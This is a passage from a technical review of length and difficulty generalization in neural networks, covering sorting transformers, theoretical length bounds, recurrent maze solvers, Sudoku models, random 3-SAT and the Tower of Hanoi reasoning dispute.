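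Such an experiment would be more informative with labels after every update, like those Liu and colleagues used for parity. Parity is the dial task with only two settings, and small transformers often cannot learn even that from final answers alone. Without the extra labels, a model might therefore fail on both tasks because of how it was trained.

### Two ways to sort 16 numbers

Even when a task has a short program, training may find a different solution. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers without position encodings to sort 16 different numbers, and the models reached 100% accuracy at this length. When they switched off the second attention layer, some models still sorted perfectly, while others failed almost completely because they relied on both layers. With both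 layers on, the models that relied on both could sort much longer lists almost perfectly, but those that used only the first could not. The training runs differed only in their random initial weights.

The difference comes from how close together the numbers are, and longer lists drawn from the same range have closer numbers. If a list contains K different numbers from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is (N + 1)/(K + 1). With N = 256, this gap is about 15 for a list of 16 numbers, 2 for a list of 128, and 1 when the list contains all 256. The one-layer solution did not reliably distinguish close numbers, even at the training length. Among models trained on lists of 32, the two-layer solutions were perfect on 32 consecutive numbers, while the one-layer solutions averaged 89% accuracy on individual predictions.

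Gatmiry and colleagues thus kept the list length fixed and still found the weakness that made the models fail on longer lists. Random test lists would not have revealed it, because they almost never consist of consecutive numbers, just as random sums rarely contain long carry chains.

Small changes in the scale of the initial weights determined which solution the models learned. When both layers had a scale of 0.01, 26% of the models learned the two-layer solution. Raising the second layer's scale to 0.013 increased this to 100%, and raising the first layer's to 0.012 instead reduced it to zero.

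More complex solutions sometimes generalize worse. When the task was to find the smallest number, the one-layer solutions did better on longer lists than the two-layer solutions, which had trouble when many numbers were close to the smallest, as happens more often in long lists. The failure in sorting disappeared when each layer had two attention heads, so it may not affect larger models. But for small models at least, neither a short program nor perfect accuracy at the training length is enough to predict performance on longer inputs.

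### How long the training inputs must be

Huang and colleagues' theorem guarantees success once the training inputs are long enough. To use it, a developer would need to know how long that is.

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first estimates for transformers with one or two layers. For any long input, they construct a shorter one on which both models being compared behave almost the same as on the long one. If the two models agree on all short inputs, they must then nearly agree on long ones too. For one layer, the sufficient length is at most proportional to the larger of these two terms:

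- 2^(p/γ), where p is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest gap between different attention scores;
- L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε², where L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period of the position encoding, |Σ| is the number of different tokens, τ is how far back the model can use exact distances, and ε is the allowed error.

With 8 bits and a gap of 0.5, the first term is already 65,536. This length is sufficient but may be much more than necessary.

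*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) provides another guarantee for a restricted class of two-layer C-RASP programs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* then proved that no computable bound covers all two-layer C-RASP programs. This holds even for a learner that knows the maximum size of the program, sees every string up to the chosen length with its correct label, and has unlimited time. The argument goes as follows:

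1. Suppose we could compute, for any program size, a length N such that any two different programs of at most that size disagree on some string no longer than N.
2. We could then determine whether a given program accepts any string at all. We would compare it with a program that rejects everything, on all strings up to length N.
3. A two-layer C-RASP program can check whether the numbers of different symbols in a string satisfy equations such as x + y = z and x · y = z. For any polynomial equation, we can therefore write a program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers.
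4. The test in step 2 would then tell us whether any such equation has a solution. Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can do this for all equations.

The required length therefore grows faster than any computable function of program size. Suppose a developer tests a model on every string of up to 1,000 tokens and finds no mistakes. To conclude that the model is correct at every length, the developer would have to know that 1,000 tokens is long enough, and no general formula can determine this. Reading the model's program would not solve the problem in general either, because no algorithm can decide whether any two given C-RASP programs agree on every input.

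However, this result is about the worst case. It is still possible to prove that a particular program works at every length, and this is easy for the counting program above. Real models also have a maximum input length, so a complete test is finite, but it is far too large to run because there are about 10⁷⁷ bit strings of length 256.

Real computers work with fixed precision, which makes the theoretical problem easier. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that fixed-precision transformers correspond to a smaller class of C-RASP programs, for which a bound on the required string length is computable. But the bound is exponential in the size of the program, and some programs require strings that long. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) studies this smaller class because transformers generalize well on it in experiments and computable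 bounds are possible for any number of layers.

Very long test strings may be less of an obstacle if they are repetitive. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* measures the length of strings after compression, so a thousand repetitions of "ab" count as a few symbols. On this measure, the required length grows only polynomially with program size, although the number of training examples can still grow exponentially. Developers could therefore test a model on a few very long, regular strings as well as random ones, but passing would not guarantee that the model is correct at every length.

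## Mazes that grow in size or change in structure

A transformer may fail on a longer problem because the problem includes positions the model didn't see in training, or because it takes more steps than the model's layers can carry out. These explanations mostly don't apply to recurrent convolutional networks, which researchers have tested on mazes much larger than those in training.

A convolutional network computes new values for each point of an image from a small window around it, usually 3×3 pixels, and applies the same learned rule everywhere. It has no position encoding, so a junction in a large maze looks the same as one in a small maze. Only the edge of the image gives any clue to position. A recurrent network applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so if a larger maze needs more steps, the experimenter can run more iterations without changing any weights.

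The mazes are grids of squares, each either a wall or open. A 9×9 maze has room for 5×5 cells with walls or passages between them, and a 99×99 maze has room for 50×50. The longest possible route is 49 squares in the 9×9 maze and 4,999 in the 99×99 maze, so the step count can grow about a hundredfold.

### Running the network for longer

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained networks on 50,000 9×9 mazes and tested them on 10,000 mazes of 13×13. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the labelled route exactly. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes, and they solved over 70% when they ran for five more iterations.

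Ordinary feed-forward networks, which have separate weights in every layer, did worse at the same depth. With 44 layers, they solved 22.5% of the larger mazes, while the recurrent networks solved 29.7%. Information can travel equally far across the image in both kinds of network, so the difference must come from reusing the same weights.

The early recurrent networks had a weakness that Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call overthinking: if they ran for too long, their answers got worse again. Bansal and colleagues made two changes:

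- **Input recall.** The network receives the original maze again at every iteration, so it cannot lose track of the problem.
- **Progressive training.** The network runs for a random number of iterations, and training treats the result as a new starting point. The network then has to reach the solution in a further random number of iterations, and only these affect the weights. This discourages behaviour tied to a particular iteration, such as the fifth.

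DT-Net, trained on 9×9 mazes with at most 30 iterations, solved 97% of 59×59 mazes. Without progressive training it solved 83%, and networks without recall failed completely at this size. DT-Net also solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201, and 20 of the 26 failures had only one wrong pixel.

The same method worked on the running parity of a string of bits. Networks trained on 32-bit strings solved 97% of 512-bit strings, a far larger increase in length than the one at which the transformers failed in the parity experiments. However, the values needed at each step are adjacent, and a convolutional network combines neighbouring values by design, so it avoids the transformers' problem of finding the right bit.

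Bansal and colleagues also tested chess puzzles, which get harder without getting larger. They trained on the 600,000 easiest puzzles and tested on the next 100,000. Recall and progressive training improved accuracy by only about 4%. This suggests that extra iterations help less when difficulty does not come from size. However, the puzzles' ratings reflect how human players did on them, and Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings may be a poor measure of the computation required.

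### Changing the size, the start and the loops separately

The training mazes also contained no loops, so exactly one route joined any two points, and the start was always at a dead end, with only one open neighbour. The larger test mazes had the same two properties, so the tests could not show whether the networks depended on them.

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, changed each property separately. They tested DT-Net and PI-Net, a network from *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (2022). PI-Net uses a numerical solver to look for a state that the recurrent block leaves unchanged, instead of running for a set number of iterations. Its training encourages it to reach the same result from different starting states.

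Both networks had trained only on 9×9 mazes. An answer was correct if it was a valid route of minimal length:

| Test mazes | DT-Net | PI-Net |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9, as in training | 100% | 100% |
| Up to 99×99, otherwise as in training | 100% with 3,000 iterations | Near-perfect on smaller mazes, lower above 59×59 |
| 9×9, start may have several open neighbours | 72% | 94% |
| Mazes with loops | Sharp fall | Nearly the same fall |

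More iterations did not help with the new starts or the loops. Knutson and colleagues used 100 mazes per size in the start and size tests because large mazes took hours to compute. Small differences are therefore uncertain, but a fall from 100% to 72% is too large to be chance.

DT-Net did better than the other network on large mazes but worse on new starting positions, so performance on larger mazes did not predict performance on mazes with a different structure.

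### Dead-end filling

Knutson and colleagues noticed that DT-Net's wrong answers on mazes with loops often contained the whole loop. This is typical of dead-end filling, a simple method for solving mazes:

1. Mark every open cell.
2. Find each marked cell that has only one marked neighbour and is neither the start nor the goal. Unmark it.
3. Repeat until no such cells remain.

For example, in this maze S is the start, G is the goal, and lines are open passages:

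```
S-A-B-G
  | |
E-C D-F
```

E and F are dead ends, so the method removes them first. Removing them turns C and D into dead ends, so the method removes those next. The remaining cells, S, A, B and G, are the route.

*The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains that removing a dead end other than the start or goal never affects the solution, and that in a maze without loops, repeating this step removes every cell off the route. A connected maze without loops always has at least two dead ends, so the process can stop only when the start and goal are the only two left. A loop-free maze with just two dead ends is a single corridor, which here is the route from start to goal.

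Now suppose we open the wall between C and D:

```
S-A-B-G
  | |
E-C-D-F
```

The method still removes E and F, but C and D now each have two neighbours, so they stay marked. The answer contains the loop A, B, D, C, although the shortest route is still S, A, B, G. More iterations don't change the answer, because no dead ends remain.

Dead-end filling decides each cell using only its immediate neighbours, so a convolutional network can carry it out easily. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, trained a model with only 18 parameters on 30×30 mazes with a single route. It learned dead-end filling and solved all 1,000 test mazes. A version with three parameters set by hand did equally well. Hoover and colleagues did not test larger mazes, but they warn that high scores on such puzzles are not evidence that a model can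 handle harder tasks.

A larger maze without loops takes more steps to solve but is hardly any harder algorithmically, because the rule for each cell stays the same and the network only has to apply it for longer.

### Whether DT-Net learned this method

Knutson and colleagues compared DT-Net's answers with those of dead-end filling on about 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. The answers were identical 98.8% of the time. Agreement on correct answers is weak evidence that DT-Net uses dead-end filling, because any two successful methods agree on a maze with one route. The shared errors on mazes with loops are much stronger evidence, since two different methods would be unlikely to make exactly the same mistakes.

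PI-Net's answers matched much less often. They usually looked similar to those of dead-end filling but had some segments missing.

The start-position test counts against the claim that DT-Net learned dead-end filling. If the start in the first maze above were at A instead of S, the method would still work, even though A has three open neighbours. It would remove S, E and F, then C and D, and leave A, B and G. Dead-end filling solves every loop-free maze wherever the start is, so a network that had fully learned it would not have failed on 28% of them.

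The failure rate on unfamiliar starts was probably even higher, because Knutson and colleagues chose the start at random from all the cells, and some of these mazes still started at a dead end.

DT-Net may have learned a shortcut for the squares around the start. In training, the start's only open neighbour was always on the route, so a network could learn to mark every open square next to the start. That rule is wrong when the start has more than one open neighbour. It would explain why many mistakes were in or next to the start, why accuracy fell as the number of neighbours rose, and why the failure rate stayed about the same in larger mazes. But it would not explain why some answers were also missing large parts of the route.

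DT-Net therefore seems to have learned something very close to dead-end filling that depends on the start being at a dead end. Its success on 99×99 mazes is strong evidence that it can generalize to larger mazes of the kind it trained on, but not that it learned to solve mazes in general, since it could not reliably solve 9×9 mazes with a different starting position.

### Whether loops change the task

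The test with loops is arguably unfair. In a maze without loops, "the only route", "the shortest route" and "every cell that is not part of a dead end" all describe the same cells. The training labels fit all three descriptions, so the network could not learn which one the experimenters meant. A maze with loops may also have several valid routes, and a network that marks two equally short ones gets no credit.

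Knutson and colleagues suggest that this is goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations. On this view, DT-Net may be doing what it learned to do well, and the problem is that the training data did not fully specify the task.

I think this objection is largely right about what the loop test can show.

Loops do not always create ambiguity. The second maze above has a unique shortest route, but nothing in training indicated that length mattered. The failure is still important to anyone who wants to use the network on mazes with loops, though it is weaker evidence that the network failed to learn the task it was given.

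The start-position test avoids this problem because the maze still has exactly one route between start and goal, so all three descriptions still give the same answer. The maze size is also unchanged, which rules out longer inputs, new positions and a greater maximum number of steps. Like the 30-bit parity strings with an unfamiliar number of ones, these mazes differ from the training data in a property unrelated to length.

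### Adding loops to the training data

Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9×9 mazes, some of which had loops. They controlled the number of loops through percolation, the probability of opening each remaining wall between two cells. A 9×9 maze has 16 such walls, so at a percolation of 0.01, about 15% of the training mazes had at least one loop. Even this setting greatly improved overall accuracy on a test set that included many mazes with loops.

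However, the new networks generalized less well to larger mazes. Their answers also followed no clear method, and their accuracy fell as the test mazes became less like the training mazes. More varied data fixed one failure but did not produce a network that could handle changes in both size and structure.

Part of the difficulty with larger mazes may come from loops. At a percolation of 0.01, a 9×9 maze has an average of 0.16 extra openings, while a 49×49 maze, which has 576 walls that could open, has about 5.8. Larger mazes therefore have more loops on average at any fixed percolation above zero. An experimenter could separate the effects of size and loops by keeping the number of loops constant as the maze grows. Each training setting also had only one network of each type, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

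### Newer networks

In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the same 9×9 mazes. It has about 10,000 weights, while DT-Net has about 780,000. Each cell takes input only from its immediate neighbours, and the cells update at random times instead of all together. Extra walls surround the maze, so its edge looks like any other wall. The network solved all the 201×201 test mazes, while DT-Net solved 74%.

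Etcheverry and colleagues say the learned method seems exact. The network first explores many paths at once, then removes dead ends by working back from them. But the evidence for exactness comes from larger mazes with one solution each, and DT-Net failed on new start positions despite a perfect score at 99×99.

For mazes with several routes, they trained a separate network with about 41,000 weights. After training on 30×30 mazes, it reached 94.7% accuracy on mazes of the same size, whereas the smaller network was perfect on single-route mazes with about 45 times the area. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the larger network had only 1,000 training mazes instead of 50,000, but the result fits the difference in algorithmic difficulty. To choose between routes, a network has to work out something like each cell's distance from the goal, which takes more memory than marking whether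 a cell is still open.

A change in structure can also make mazes easier. In *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata*, Spitznagel and Keuper (2026) trained a related network on 30×30 mazes. It found a shortest route in about 94% of test mazes from the same source as the training mazes, and in 99.4% of mazes of the same size from a different generator. The mazes from the second generator were apparently easier, so this result is weaker evidence of general maze solving than success on unfamiliar mazes of equal or greater difficulty would be.

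## Sudoku and satisfiability problems on inputs of fixed size

DT-Net failed on mazes no larger than those in its training set because their structure was new. Sudoku allows the same kind of test over a much wider range of difficulty. A 9×9 puzzle has 81 cells. Some contain digits, called clues, and the solver must fill the rest so that every row, column and 3×3 block contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. A model that reads one token per cell gets 81 tokens in the same positions, however hard the puzzle is. If it fills in the whole grid at once, the output length is constant too.

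Enlarging the grid would lose this advantage. For example, *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, scored 100% on 4×4 puzzles and 21.67% on 9×9 ones. The larger grids have more cells, more digits and longer chains of deductions, so the drop has no single explanation.

### Blanks and backtracks

The number of blanks is a poor measure of difficulty. A puzzle needs at least 17 clues to have a unique solution, so 17-clue puzzles have the most blanks. Yet Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, point out that these puzzles are often easy. So few clues can determine the whole grid only if their information overlaps very little, which tends to leave many direct deductions. Williams (2026), in *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty*, shows two 17-clue puzzles that need no guessing, because at every stage some cell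 has only one possible digit, or some digit has only one possible cell in a row, column or block.

A better measure is how often a solver has to guess and undo the guess. A typical solver works like this:

1. Fill in every cell whose digit follows directly from the rules.
2. If blanks remain, choose one and try one of its possible digits.
3. Go back to step 1. If some cell has no possible digit left, undo everything since the last guess and try the next digit.

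Wang and colleagues counted how often a fast solver called tdoku backtracks, or returns to an earlier guess. Their dataset, Sudoku-Extreme, averages 22 backtracks per puzzle, while a recent collection of handmade puzzles averages 0.45.

Backtracks measure only the search part of algorithmic difficulty. A puzzle with no backtracks can still take many steps if each deduction depends on the one before. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) estimates the longest such chain in each puzzle. One of its networks, which solves a puzzle by repeatedly updating its internal state, needed more updates for puzzles with longer chains (a correlation of 0.85). The correlation was only 0.32 for a second network with a different recurrent design, so the effect of a longer chain depends on the model even when the grids are the same size.

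Measures of search also depend on the solver. Williams used an optimization program to prove that each of the two 17-clue puzzles has only one solution. One proof took no iterations and the other took 16,367. Without the program's initial simplification step, the counts rose to 16,681 and 26,353. *Toward a Universal Characterization of Sudoku Puzzle Difficulty* (2025) compared two solver-based measures with the difficulty labels on 1,320 puzzles from five websites. Both measures agreed with the labels on four sites, and neither did on the fifth.

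### Small recurrent models on hard puzzles

Wang and colleagues built the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) for tasks like these. It has 27 million parameters and two recurrent parts. The fast part updates its state several times for each update of the slow part, which produces the answer. They trained HRM on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and many shuffled versions of them, and it solved 55.0% of the test puzzles. Three language models from early 2025 and an ordinary transformer of HRM's size solved none.

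The ordinary transformer reached only 16.9%, even with about 3.8 million training puzzles. Adding layers helped, but making the model wider did not. Since every puzzle has 81 cells, neither input length nor new positions can explain the low score. The benefit of extra layers suggests that the model had too few sequential steps, as in the hop tasks.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced HRM's two networks with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which keeps a current answer and a separate working state. The network updates the working state six times and then the answer once, repeating this cycle three times per round. Over up to 16 rounds, this adds up to as many as 672 layer applications. With 5 million parameters, TRM solved 87.4% of the test puzzles. A version with four layers and half as many updates to the working state solved 79.5%, so reusing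 a small network worked better than enlarging it.

The version that reached 87.4% accuracy replaces attention with learned weights that connect particular cells. This works because the grid is fixed, so cell 1 and cell 81, for example, have the same relation in every puzzle. With attention, accuracy was 74.7%. Fixing the input size therefore removes a confound, but it also lets a model learn rules tied to particular positions.

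Later work has reproduced the main result. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) reports 87.63% for its own run of TRM. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) got an average of 88.3% from the best saved versions of two runs. The final versions averaged only 77.3% because accuracy on new puzzles fell late in training. They chose the best versions using some of the test puzzles, so the 88.3% is slightly inflated.

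| Model, trained on 1,000 puzzles | Parameters | Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 27 million | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% |
| TRM with fixed connections between cells | 5 million | 87.4% |
| The same, rerun by Glass and colleagues | 5 million | 88.3% best, 77.3% final |
| Simplified model of Glass and colleagues | 5 million | 92.1% best, 91.2% final |

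The division into fast and slow parts seems unnecessary. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), the best saved version of a recurrent transformer with a single state solved 51.4% of 500 puzzles, close to HRM's published score. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that TRM dropped to 71.9% with only one state, but the simplified model of Glass and colleagues also has one state, and it did better than TRM. Different parts of that state change at different speeds, and the model reads its answer only from the slower parts. Without this averaging over time, its accuracy fell to 55.0%.

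None of these scores measures easy-to-hard generalization, because the training and test puzzles come from the same mixture. About 27% of the puzzles in that mixture came from easier collections, so a single accuracy figure combines very different levels of difficulty. The results show that a small recurrent network can learn to solve hard Sudoku puzzles from 1,000 examples, most of which are hard.

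### Unfinished computations and puzzles with one blank

A recurrent model can fail on a hard puzzle because its method doesn't work or because it stops too early. Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, separated these causes by running two trained TRMs for 512 rounds instead of 16, without changing their weights. They used 1,000 puzzles from a list of the hardest ones known to members of an online Sudoku forum.

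| Model | Solved within 16 rounds | Solved within 512 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| TRM with attention | 59.2% | 87.5% |
| TRM with fixed connections | 74.4% | 91.9% |

More than two thirds of the initial failures were therefore unfinished computations. The attention model almost never lost a solution once it had found one, so the higher score does not come from counting solutions that appeared briefly by chance during a long run.

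The puzzles that the attention model never solved had a slightly lower median difficulty rating in the dataset than the others. The number of backtracks is a reasonable measure of how hard a puzzle is for tdoku, but it did not predict which of these very hard puzzles the network would fail to solve.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, gave HRM grids that were complete except for one row or one cell. HRM kept the right answer on only about 75% of them, and it sometimes failed throughout on a puzzle with a single blank. Such puzzles are easy by any solver-based measure, but HRM had trained on puzzles with many blanks. The parity models had a similar problem when a 30-bit string had fewer ones than any string in training.

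Ren and Liu then added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the missing digits filled in. This removed the failures on nearly complete grids and also raised accuracy on the hard puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%.

Researchers disagree about what HRM does between its first and last rounds. Wang and colleagues thought its intermediate answers resembled a search with backtracking. Ren and Liu found that the error on a puzzle often stays flat for many rounds and then suddenly drops to zero, which they describe as guessing. They also found that the model can get stuck on a wrong answer. They raised accuracy to 96.9% by adding easier puzzles, varying the input and combining several saved models. This supports the view that many failures come from getting stuck, but it doesn't establish which algorithm the network runs.

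### Training with few blanks and testing with many

*DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026) tests easy-to-hard generalization in Sudoku. It defines one problem as harder than another if its shortest solution is longer, and makes problems harder by enlarging them or giving less information. The DART training method replaces the exact answer with slightly noisy versions of it. A second network, the critic, learns to tell these from the model's outputs, and the model learns to produce outputs the critic rates highly.

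For Sudoku, they blanked out 20% of the cells in 1,000 solved grids, which leaves about 16 blanks per puzzle. They trained a small TRM on these and tested it on puzzles with about 24, 32 and 40 blanks:

| Blank cells in test | Standard training | DART | DART with twice the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95.5% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| 40% | 78.1% | 81.4% | 81.6% |
| 50% | 32.3% | 37.5% | 38.5% |

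Input length, output length and positions stayed the same, so none of them can explain the drop. Doubling the computation hardly helped, which is evidence against the model just needing more time. However, the number of blanks was new to the model, and Ren and Liu's result suggests that this can cause failures by itself.

Another problem is that Tran and colleagues removed digits at random and describe no check that each puzzle has only one solution. Suppose one row has 3 and 7 in two columns, and another row has 7 and 3 in the same columns. If these four cells lie in only two blocks, swapping the 3s and 7s gives another valid grid, so the puzzle has at least two solutions when all four are blank. The probability that all four cells of a given rectangle like this are blank is about 0.1% with 16 blanks and 5.5% with 40. A typical solved grid has roughly 11 such rectangles, so perhaps half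 of the puzzles with 40 blanks have more than one solution, compared with about 1% of the training puzzles. Scoring against the original grid would count some valid answers as wrong.

DART helped much more on mazes, where the harder problems were larger. With standard training, models trained on 9×9 mazes solved an average of 73.9% of 31×31 mazes, although one run solved nearly all of them and another only 47.9%. With DART, the average was 99.9%. A method can therefore nearly eliminate failures on larger problems but do little for problems with less information, even though both count as "harder" under the definition.

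### Random 3-SAT with 85 clauses

An experimenter can change the amount of search a satisfiability problem requires by changing the ratio of clauses to variables. A 3-SAT formula has variables that can be true or false, and clauses that each list three conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". An assignment of values satisfies the formula if every clause has at least one condition that holds. The task is to find such an assignment or determine that none exists.

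The difficulty of a random formula depends mainly on the ratio of clauses to variables. When the ratio is low, almost any formula has many solutions, so one is easy to find. When it is high, contradictions usually appear quickly. The hardest formulas tend to lie in between, near a ratio of 4.267, where large random formulas switch abruptly from almost always having a solution to almost never having one.

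An experimenter can therefore keep 85 clauses, and so 255 conditions, in every problem and change only the number of variables. A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of solutions with n variables is 2ⁿ × (7/8)⁸⁵:

| Variables | Clauses per variable | Possible assignments | Expected solutions | Typical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.125 | about 1.1 trillion | about 13 million | Mostly easy |
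| 20 | 4.25 | about 1 million | about 12 | Near the hard threshold |
| 10 | 8.5 | 1,024 | about 0.01 | Over-constrained |

The formulas in the middle row average 12 solutions, but some have many more and others have none. With only 20 variables, the change from solvable to unsolvable is gradual.

*Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024) and *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) test language models on random 3-SAT. Random formulas avoid the biases of a particular subject area, and the ratio of clauses to variables controls how constrained they are. If the number of clauses were fixed and a model did worse near the satisfiability threshold than on either side of it, input length could not explain the drop.

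The number of variable names still changes, from 40 to 10, and each name appears about 6 times in the first case and 26 times in the last. Names like x7 and x27 may also differ in token count, but giving every variable a two-digit number avoids this. Since the number of names falls steadily across the three cases, it would not easily explain a dip in the middle case.

But a shortcut could also produce that dip. If a model only has to say whether a solution exists, it can answer "yes" when the formula contains many different variable names and "no" when it contains few. It would be right almost every time with 40 or 10 variables and wrong much more often with 20, without searching for a solution. Experimenters can prevent this by including equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable formulas at each ratio, or by using only solvable formulas and requiring the model to give a satisfying assignment.

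### Millions of steps in short segments

A Sudoku grid always has 81 cells, but a model that writes out its reasoning produces much more text for a hard puzzle, which reintroduces unfamiliar positions. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, found a way to avoid this. They trained transformers to imitate a solver that always picks the blank cell with the fewest candidate digits, tries those digits in increasing order, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Each line of the written reasoning names a cell and its remaining candidates.

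In the summarized version, the model stops after about 512 tokens of reasoning and writes a summary of the clues and its current choices. It then continues from the summary alone. Each segment has a similar length however long the search lasts, because the solver only needs to store the state of one grid.

A six-layer model with 19 million parameters learned this procedure well. A model of the same size that used an ordinary chain of thought was trained on reasoning of up to 16,384 tokens, but its accuracy fell well before that length. Increasing the numerical precision did not help, but adding two layers made the model nearly perfect up to the training limit. The models that used an ordinary chain of thought still failed on puzzles that needed much longer reasoning than those in training.

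Brösamle and Eckstein then trained a larger summarizing model, with 12 layers and 85 million parameters, only on puzzles whose full reasoning fits in a set number of tokens. They tested it on 10,000 random puzzles and on the 100 with the longest reasoning, which need between 1.1 and 9.5 million tokens each:

| Longest reasoning in training | Random test puzzles | 100 hardest puzzles |
|---|---|---|
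| 2,048 tokens | 99.34% | 69 solved |
| 4,096 tokens | 99.96% | 92 solved |
| 8,192 tokens | 99.97% | 91 solved |
| 16,384 tokens | 99.95% | 94 solved |

The hardest puzzles need over 250 times as much reasoning as any training puzzle in the second row. This is strong evidence that a transformer can handle far more steps than it saw in training when its positions stay familiar. Such long searches also require very high accuracy at each step. If any single error ruined the search, a model could average at most one error in about 12 million tokens to finish a million-token search 92% of the time.

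The summaries keep positions familiar, but they also remove old steps that the model no longer needs, much as Anil and colleagues hid the irrelevant tokens in parity scratchpads. The comparison with ordinary chain of thought therefore cannot separate the improvement due to familiar positions from the improvement due to fewer distractors.

The training data included every step of the solver's method, so the model did not have to discover how to search. A harder puzzle only required more steps of the same kind. The result concerns carrying out a known procedure for longer, and it depends on the task's memory requirement staying fixed. A larger grid would also require longer summaries.

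The length of the reasoning is also specific to this solver. Swapping all the 1s and 9s in a puzzle leaves it just as hard for a person, but the solver tries small digits first, so it may now guess correctly where it previously guessed wrong. This could move the puzzle from the hardest group to a much easier one.

An experimenter could test whether models generalize to problems that need more search by training on puzzles that take few backtracks to solve and testing on puzzles that take many, with the same number of blanks in both. Averaging the backtracks over many relabelled copies of each puzzle would make the measure less dependent on the order of guesses. Williams's benchmark would be a useful starting point, since it has 500 puzzles with a unique solution for every number of clues from 17 to 80. The model would also have to fill in the grid directly or have enough output tokens to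 write out its reasoning. Otherwise, a failure caused by the token limit could be mistaken for a failure to search.

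## Tower of Hanoi: number of moves, output length and planning

In the Tower of Hanoi, the rule for choosing a move stays simple as disks are added, but the answer roughly doubles in length with each one, unlike in Sudoku, where the search can get harder while the answer stays the same length. The puzzle has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. To do this, the solver moves the top N − 1 disks out of the way, moves the largest disk, and then moves the others back on top of it. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^N − 1 in total.

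The puzzle's description hardly grows with N, so output length is a serious confound here, but input length is not. In June 2025 the puzzle became central to a dispute about whether language models can reason. The dispute concerned models that had already been trained, and outsiders don't know which puzzle sizes were in their training data. The results therefore don't measure easy-to-hard generalization directly, but they raise the same problem of distinguishing possible causes of failure.

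### Accuracy collapse in four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. These included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They used four puzzles and set the difficulty of each by its size, N:

| Puzzle | What N counts | Fewest moves | Where models failed |
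|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | 2^N − 1 | From 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker jumping | Checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 | Around N = 4 (24 moves) |
| River crossing | Pairs of people | Roughly proportional to N | Mostly from N = 3 (11 moves) |
| Blocks world | Blocks to restack | Roughly proportional to N | Varied; DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.1% at N = 4 and near zero at N = 30 |

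Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. On the Tower of Hanoi, DeepSeek-R1 scored 18.2% with eight disks and close to zero with nine.

Two other findings suggested that length alone did not explain the collapse. Near the point of collapse, the models began writing fewer thinking tokens, although most were far below their token limit. When Shojaee and colleagues put a solving algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and checker jumping, accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as without it. They concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalizes beyond a certain complexity.

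### Moves as a measure of difficulty

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment by Lawsen (2025). Lawsen is the only listed author, but according to a note on the first page, Anthropic's Claude Opus did enough to be first author and the preprint server's rules forbid this. Lawsen contributed the main idea and ran the experiments, and Claude did most of the writing.

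Lawsen's most important objection is that the number of moves measures how long a solution takes to carry out and not how hard it is to find. The Tower of Hanoi can be solved with a fixed rule:

1. On odd-numbered moves, move the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed circular direction. The direction depends on whether N is odd or even.
2. On even-numbered moves, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

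Checker jumping has fewer moves but needs more foresight. Red checkers start on the left and blue ones on the right, with one empty space between them, and the two colours must swap sides. A checker can only move forward, either into the empty space next to it or over one checker of the other colour. From R R _ B B, sliding the second red checker gives R _ R B B. If we then slide the first one, we get _ R R B B, and no legal move is left. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver can always undo a bad move.

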